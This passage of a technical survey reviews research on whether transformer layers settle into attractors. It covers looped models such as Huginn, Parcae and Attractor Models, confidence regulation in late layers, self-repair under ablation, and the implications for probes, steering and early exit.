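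Blayney and colleagues prove that this happens in any loop that reaches a fixed point. Suppose running layers $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ in order returns the state $X$ unchanged, and let $Y = B_1(X)$. Running $B_2$ and $B_3$ from $Y$ gives $X$, and running $B_1$ again gives $Y$. So $Y$ is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later, and the same argument applies to every layer. In Retrofitted Llama, the states of successive loops trace almost the same closed path.

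Attention repeats too, because nearly identical states produce nearly identical attention weights. Within a single loop of a settled model, the layers still make large updates and do different things, so looking at one loop alone would not reveal the equilibrium.

Geiping and colleagues also found Huginn tokens whose states orbit or drift steadily in one direction. One was the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in only about 0.02% of GSM8K tokens, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. These rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. Their method counts a token as settled if the cosine between its state and its final state is at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops, so it would miss small orbits.

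### Why the input has to come back

If a loop shrinks the distances between states and receives the prompt only at the start, the prompt's effect eventually fades. For example, repeatedly applying the map $x \to 0.5x$ brings every starting point toward 0. Adding the input $e$ at every step, as in $x \to 0.5x + e$, gives each prompt its own fixed point at $2e$.

This technique, called input injection, makes each prompt define a different map, so a looped model doesn't need a separate basin for each answer. It can contract everywhere and still give different answers to different prompts.

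Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the loop as

$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be + R(h_t, e),$$

where $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over, $B$ adds the input, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. Without $R$, the loop settles if the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the size of $A$'s largest eigenvalue, is below 1. If $A$ is a single number, a value of 0.5 halves a disturbance at every loop, 1 preserves it, and 1.1 makes it grow without limit. In a residual loop without injection, the old state carries over whole, so $A$ is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1.

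Blayney and colleagues measured $\rho(A)$ in four trained models that settle:

| Model | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

They caution that the linear analysis doesn't hold for Huginn, which normalises the residual stream itself.

Even where the analysis holds, it leaves out $R$. The map $x \to 0.5x + 1$ can be written as $x + (1 - 0.5x)$, which has $A = 1$ but still converges because $R = 1 - 0.5x$ moves the state toward 2. A loop with $A = 0.5$ and $R = 0.8x$ multiplies the state by 1.3 each time. A low spectral radius therefore makes settling easier but doesn't guarantee it.

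Prairie and colleagues found that in training runs that diverged, the learned matrix $A$ had a spectral radius of 1 or more. Their model, Parcae, makes $A$ diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, which keeps its spectral radius below 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while an unconstrained looped model did so only at the lowest.

Blayney and colleagues then varied the spectral radius directly by replacing $A$ with a fixed number in small Parcae-style models. They trained these models with at most 16 loops. With $A = 1$, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when they ran more than 16 loops. With $A = 0.25$, both remained stable. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Huginn and Ouro, which differ in many other ways.

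### When only the direction settles

Blayney and colleagues also tested loops of 12 layers with random weights, to separate the effects of design from those of training. None of the designs was stable without injection. Injection stabilised most of them, but not the one with normalisation placed as in Ouro.

The states in the Pre-LN loops without injection grew without limit, but they looked as if they had converged because their cosine with the state at loop 128 was high. If a state starts at (1, 0) and each loop adds (0, 1), it is (1, 10) after ten loops and (1, 128) after 128. The cosine between these two states is 0.996, although they are 118 apart and the state still moves by 1 at every loop.

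The model normalises its state before decoding it, so its prediction might still settle, but nothing would pull a disturbed state back. As in the earlier example of perpendicular updates in an ordinary stack, the state's direction changes little only because the state has become so long.

### Stages within loops

The layers in a loop also perform different functions, much as layers do in the four-stage account of ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over the preceding tokens, then compared the pattern within one loop with the pattern across an ordinary model.

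| Looped model | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | −0.24 |

Retrofitted Llama inherited its layers from an ordinary model, so its high score isn't surprising. The results for Parcae and Ouro are more interesting because these models learned their stages from scratch. Huginn is the exception, probably because it normalises the residual stream in every layer.

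In Ouro, the accuracy of answers decoded with the logit lens falls at the start of each loop after the first and then recovers. The early layers seem to turn a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the rest of the loop can process. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also finds that Ouro erases some content between loops and derives it again. Huginn keeps such content between loops. When it was asked about the capital of the country famous for sushi, its state contained "Tokyo" by the second or third loop and still contained it at the sixteenth.

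A model can therefore compute in stages and still converge. The layers in Parcae's loop do different jobs in order, while the state at the end of each loop approaches a fixed point.

When Ouro runs for more than the four loops used in its training, its stages drift and its benchmark scores fall. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that Ouro's developers first tried eight loops but reduced the number after sudden jumps in the loss. Huginn's performance holds steady or improves in the same kind of test. But a fixed point isn't always the right goal. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a model has to update at every step, so a state that stops changing can't represent the next step.

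### Training a model to find its equilibrium

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, make the equilibrium part of the design. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary stack of layers, the backbone, first proposes an output state $\tilde{y}_0$. A second, usually smaller network $T$ then refines the proposal:

$$\tilde{y}_{t+1} = T(\tilde{y}_t + \tilde{y}_0).$$

A solver searches for the fixed point of this rule and stops when applying $T$ again would hardly change the state, or when it reaches a step limit. The model then decodes that state into a prediction.

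Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad simplify the gradient for language models by replacing $(I - J_f)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. In the one-number example, this gives 2 instead of the exact 4, so the gradient has the right direction but is half as large. In a test on a 60-million-parameter model, the exact gradient lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and took 2.7 times as long per step. Injection, which gives $T$ the proposal at every step, mattered far more. With it, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 12.4% when $T$ received the proposal only at the start.

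The main language experiments compared models with equal numbers of parameters and the same training data. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

The largest Attractor Model also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on the main set of benchmarks, 26.8 to 25.5, although the transformer had trained on twice as much text and had a slightly lower perplexity of 11.95. Attractor Models needed 25–31% less computation to train than Parcae. Comparing models with the same number of parameters still favours looped designs, because these use their weights more than once. *Closing the Loop* reports that other recent studies mostly find that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones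 when both use the same amount of computation.

The second set of experiments used very small models with about 1,000 training examples per task. Two earlier designs, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), repeatedly update an internal state and then output a whole puzzle solution. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad kept TRM's training method but solved for a fixed point of its update.

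| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

At 7 million parameters, solving for the fixed point made the results worse. The larger model's lead on Sudoku is smaller than it appears in the table. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reports that a version of TRM without attention solves about 87% of the Sudoku puzzles.

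Once the language models were trained, decoding the backbone's proposal directly gave almost the same quality as running the solver, and at 770 million parameters the solver made essentially no difference. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization", meaning that the backbone learns during training to propose a state already close to the fixed point.

This complicates the attractor account of ordinary models. The backbone is an ordinary stack of different layers, and its output lies near an equilibrium of $T$, a separate network that isn't used in the backbone's computation. So a state can be at a fixed point of some map even if the layers that produced it didn't converge to it step by step. It also doesn't follow that the backbone would correct a disturbance to one of its own middle layers.

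### Do the extra passes help?

Researchers usually stop a looped model early to test whether it benefits from its loops. Ha and colleagues point out that stopping early also gives the output layers a state unlike those they received in training, so the predictions may get worse even if the skipped loops weren't useful.

Their own model, Sona, has 16 ordinary layers followed by two shared blocks, each of which runs four times. Its loss was 2.64 when they stopped it after one pass and 1.22 after all eight. They then made eight passes in total while repeating one of the early passes:

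| Passes through the shared blocks | Loss |
|---|---|
| First pass only | 2.64 |
| First pass, repeated to make eight | 1.96 |
| First four passes, then the fourth repeated to make eight | 2.00 |
| All eight normal passes, including the second block | 1.22 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that distinct passes within a block contribute almost nothing. Two other versions of Sona gave similar results. But passes through the same block use the same weights, so a repeated pass differs from a normal one mainly in a learned marker for the pass number. The test therefore shows only that changing the marker doesn't help. The improvement from 2.64 to 1.96 came from running the first block eight times instead of once. Ha and colleagues attribute it to the output layers receiving a more familiar kind of state, but further processing by the block could also have contributed.

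The evidence that Huginn uses its loops is clearer. Its loss fell by about 1.8 between one loop and 32, and correcting for over- or underconfident predictions didn't reduce the gain, whereas the same correction accounted for about a quarter of Sona's gain. Almost all of Huginn's improvement came in the first 16 loops, after which the state changed by less than 3% per loop. The loops therefore seem to improve Huginn's predictions mainly before its state reaches the fixed point.

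### What ordinary stacks lack

A model doesn't contract just because it reuses layers. Ha and colleagues' noise test gave the following average growth per step, where a step is one loop in Huginn, one pass through a shared block in Sona, and one layer in the two ordinary transformers.

| Model | Reuses layers | Growth of the disturbance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | yes | 0.892 |
| Sona | yes | 1.067 |
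| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | no | 1.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 1.060 |

Training Sona for 1,000 more steps with a varying number of passes lowered its figure only to 1.053, so training with random depths doesn't explain Huginn's contraction. For the two ordinary models, the numbers don't show whether disturbances grow relative to the state, because the norm of the residual stream also grows with depth.

Ordinary models lack two of the conditions that help looped models settle. Their layers have different weights, so they don't apply the same map repeatedly, and they receive the prompt's embedding only once, before the first layer. Normalisation can help or hinder settling, depending on where it is placed. Retrofitted Llama takes its layers from an ordinary Llama, but it settles only when those layers run as a loop, with the input added at every pass and further training. Without such training, repeating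 a block of Gemma 2 2B three times lowered its accuracy, whichever block the researchers chose.

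## How should late-layer activations be interpreted?

Suppose a researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and decodes the last token's state with the logit lens. From layer 21 of 32 onwards, "Paris" is always the top prediction. It is tempting to write that the model has settled on its answer by layer 21, but several accounts of the remaining layers fit the observation:

| Description | What the remaining layers do | A test |
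|---|---|---|
| Attractor | hold the state near a stable position | disturb the state at layer 21 and see whether the gap shrinks at each later layer |
| Iterated refinement | make further small improvements to the prediction | see whether the loss against the real next word keeps falling |
| Staged computation | other jobs, such as adjusting confidence | see whether removing different late layers does different kinds of damage |
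| Dilution by Pre-LN | compute updates that are too small relative to the stream to change much | train the same model with another residual design and see whether late layers matter more |

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer. Every prediction has a settling layer by this definition, because the final layer itself always qualifies. The definition also considers only which word ranks first. If "Paris" becomes the top prediction at layer 21 with a probability of 90% and stays on top through layer 32, where its probability is 60%, the settling layer is 21, even though the combined probability of all other words has risen from 10% to 40%.

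*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, measures at each layer whether the top prediction matches the final one and how far the whole probability distribution is from the final distribution. If the top prediction matches early but the distribution is still far from the final one, the later layers are still changing the probabilities.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

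Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked such a change in GPT-2 small using 225 prompts like "As we all know, the capital of France is". The country's name became noticeable in the decoded predictions at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Both probabilities then fell sharply at the end of the stack.

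Lv and colleagues traced the fall in the correct answer's probability to two steps in the last layer. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first token and copy in very common words, such as "and" and "a". The MLP then pushes the state away from the correct answer and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. Blocking both steps raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. Earlier work had described the last layers as a "saturation" phase in which the answer keeps its top rank, but Lv and colleagues point out that rank does not show the fall in probability.

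A lower probability for "Paris" needn't reflect uncertainty about the capital, even though the mechanism is called "anti-overconfidence". Real sentences that begin like the prompt can continue with "not" or "a", and the model often predicted such words. The final drop was fairly small when the prompt included worked examples, which made it clear that a city should come next.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, write large vectors in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. These vectors hardly change any token's score directly, but they make the state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks all the scores.

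For example, suppose the state is (3, 0), normalisation rescales it to length 5, and the first number is the score for "Paris". That score becomes 5, which gives "Paris" a probability of 99.3% against a single rival with a score of 0. If a neuron adds 4 to the second number, the state becomes (3, 4), which already has length 5, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. The score for "Paris" is now 3 and its probability is 95.3%. The neuron has lowered the model's confidence without raising any other word's score.

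Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons in GPT-2 small act through the normalisation by fixing neurons at their average activation, with and without letting the normalisation respond. Much of the effect of six entropy neurons on the loss came through the normalisation, which made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The strongest entropy neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. When a passage appeared twice in a row, keeping this neuron from rising above its usual level cut the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) by up to 70%. The researchers found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

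*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a similar separation in GPT-2 Medium, where removing three such neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The separation isn't perfect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing entropy neurons can change whether a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training, and does so more often than removing random neurons. These neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones in models before and after post-training, although the models' confidence differed.

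### Calibration across the last layers

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured this at every layer with the logit lens. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m|,$$

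where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are its accuracy and average confidence. If all the answers had 90% confidence and 70% were right, the error would be 0.2.

On humanities questions from MMLU, the accuracy of the 32-layer model Phi-2 stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell until the last layer. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the late layers correct the model's confidence after it has chosen an answer. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

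The rise may partly come from the logit lens, which leaves out the last layers' normal effect. Either way, the last layers do useful work after accuracy has levelled off. Similarly, in Curth and colleagues' family stories, the entropy of the decoded predictions fell and then rose again in the final layers.

This is evidence against the idea that late layers only preserve a finished prediction. It fits refinement if refinement means lowering the loss, since hedging can lower the average loss, but not if it means that every layer makes the prediction sharper.

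Other measurements seem to conflict with this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence estimates read from internal states were best calibrated at around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse towards the end. These results could both be true if the last layers improve next-token probabilities but make it harder for a separate classifier to read whether a whole solution is right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training a model to state its confidence mainly improves a late step that turns a signal already in the pretrained model into words.

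### Updates that the next layer removes

The next layer may remove some of what a researcher finds in a state. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring updates partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Updates from layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. The pattern emerged only through training, and GPT-2 and Phi models didn't have it.

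When the researchers added extra copies of one layer's update to the stream, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. They then used the Jacobian of the next layer's update to find which directions it opposed. If that update responds to a small disturbance $\delta$ by adding $\lambda\delta$, the disturbance becomes

$$\delta + \lambda\delta = (1+\lambda)\,\delta.$$

Many of the directions in which the first update was strongest had $\lambda$ near −1, so the next layer removed them almost completely. Others had $\lambda$ near 0.5, so the next layer made them about 50% larger.

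In some directions, the removal looks like the restoring force that an attractor needs, but disturbances in other directions grow. The calculation also uses a symmetrised Jacobian, which leaves out part of how a layer turns a disturbance in one direction into a disturbance in another. In Llama, this transfer contributes heavily to the amplification described earlier.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, a layer might write both the river and the money sense of "bank", and the next might erase one. They haven't tested this directly. The opposition between consecutive layers is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model, so a feature found at layer 15 of Llama may be more likely to disappear at the next layer than one found at layer 28.

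### Self-repair

Models also compensate when an experimenter removes one of their parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top prediction, with all later outputs unchanged.
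- **Total effect:** how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt the layers above it. After the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top prediction, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the stack, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

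The model learned this without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Other researchers had suggested that models learn it from dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary training text, in models from Pythia-160M to Llama 7B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

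where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of the repair requires no response from later attention or MLPs. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal,

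$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this as a rough figure.

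They also traced part of the MLPs' response to small groups of neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "Paris" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, even the most frequent neuron was among the ten largest contributors on only 16% of the tokens examined.

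### Why repair can look like attraction

In these experiments a disturbed model partly recovers its output, as it would near an attractor. The neuron in the last example even produces a contraction, but only in the score of one word, where it shrinks any change in the head's contribution to 30% of its size.

The measurements also track only that score, so the rest of the state could stay far from its normal path. Repair through normalisation is the clearest case, because rescaling changes the length of the final state without restoring any information the head supplied. Repair is also incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshoots, and the model predicts the correct token better without the head.

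Step-by-step refinement explains some of this repair better than attractors do. Rushing and Nanda suggest that if one attention head doesn't do a job, a later head with a similar ability may do it instead. The updates must then depend on the current state rather than follow a fixed series of steps, but the state doesn't have to return to where it was. Rushing and Nanda also caution that repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms. The late MLPs fit the by-product explanation, since a layer that normally weakens a strong prediction will do less when the prediction is weaker.

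Because of self-repair, removing a component to see what it does (ablation) understates its role. In the first example, the head contributed 0.5 in the intact model, but ablation would give an estimate of only 0.2. The layer-deletion experiments have the same problem. If later layers can compensate, a harmless deletion doesn't show that the deleted layer did nothing. Ablation can still identify the most important components, because repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation fixed. They also advise against replacing outputs with zeros, because this can drastically change the length of the state.

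### Consequences for probes, steering and early exit

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to predict whether a 36-layer model's forecasts would turn out right. The probes worked best at layers 19 to 24. Even before the model began its written reasoning, a probe gave correct forecasts a higher score than wrong ones about 76% of the time. As with a lens, this doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The probe might only be detecting how easy the question is.

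Steering means adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Its effect depends on the size of the stream. A vector of length 5 turns a perpendicular state of length 20 by about 14 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. Failed steering at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the state had settled, because the vector may have been too small. The next layer may also cancel the vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this cancellation as a reason earlier work had to amplify some features to as much as ten times their highest normal value.

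Early exit saves computation by taking the prediction from an intermediate layer. The Phi-2 results show that stopping at layer 28 would keep nearly all the accuracy on the humanities questions, but the probabilities would be near their least reliable. A rule that stops as soon as the decoded confidence is high enough could therefore stop at a layer where that confidence is unreliable.

Early exit can also affect later tokens. When a model processes a token, attention at layer 30 normally reads vectors that layer 30 computed from earlier tokens' states. Those vectors don't exist if the model stopped before layer 30 on the earlier tokens. Late layers usually have little effect on later tokens, but a model can store information at one token for use at another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* reports that models gather information about their confidence from the tokens of an answer,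 store it at the first token after the answer, and retrieve it when they state their confidence. Someone who looked only at the next-word prediction at that token could conclude that the information had no purpose.

### Where in the stack errors are easiest to read

If a state had stopped changing by two-thirds of the way through the model, the layers above that point should be about as informative as the ones just below it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) offers a comparison, using a detector that reads Llama 3.1 8B's states while the model processes a question with a candidate answer, then picks the candidate most likely to be correct.

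An earlier detector used only the updates between layers. The new one also uses the state's position, described by which of 128 learned regions it falls in and its direction at six chosen layers. These additions raised average accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks that the detectors hadn't trained on. The same update can evidently mean different things in different states, so the updates alone don't fully describe a trajectory.

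The choice of layers mattered too:

| Layers used for the location information | Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Six in the first third | 63.7% |
| Six in the middle third | 75.6% |
| Six in the last third | 69.5% |
| All 32 | 74.0% |

The late states therefore differ from the middle ones by more than small refinements. This doesn't show that the model's own answer was still changing, because the candidate answer is already in the text. The late layers at its last token are predicting what comes next, and information about whether the answer is correct may matter less for that. The best layers to use also depend on the task, and on factual benchmarks, using all 32 layers worked best.

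### Checks before saying that a model has settled

1. **Specify what has settled.** It could be the top word, the whole distribution, the direction of the state or the state itself. Report the probabilities as well as the top word.
2. **Test the lens.** Compare two lenses, and check that the early answer isn't one that the lens gives for almost any text.
3. **Measure the updates in absolute terms.** Small relative updates and high cosines also occur when a growing stream keeps receiving new information.
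4. **Disturb the state.** Use realistic changes in several directions and follow the difference through every later layer, both in absolute terms and relative to the stream. A restored answer isn't enough.
5. **Remove or repeat the later layers.** Check calibration and loss as well as accuracy, and allow for self-repair and changes in normalisation.
6. **Look at other tokens.** Check whether the apparently idle layers affect later predictions, and look at individual hard tokens as well as averages.
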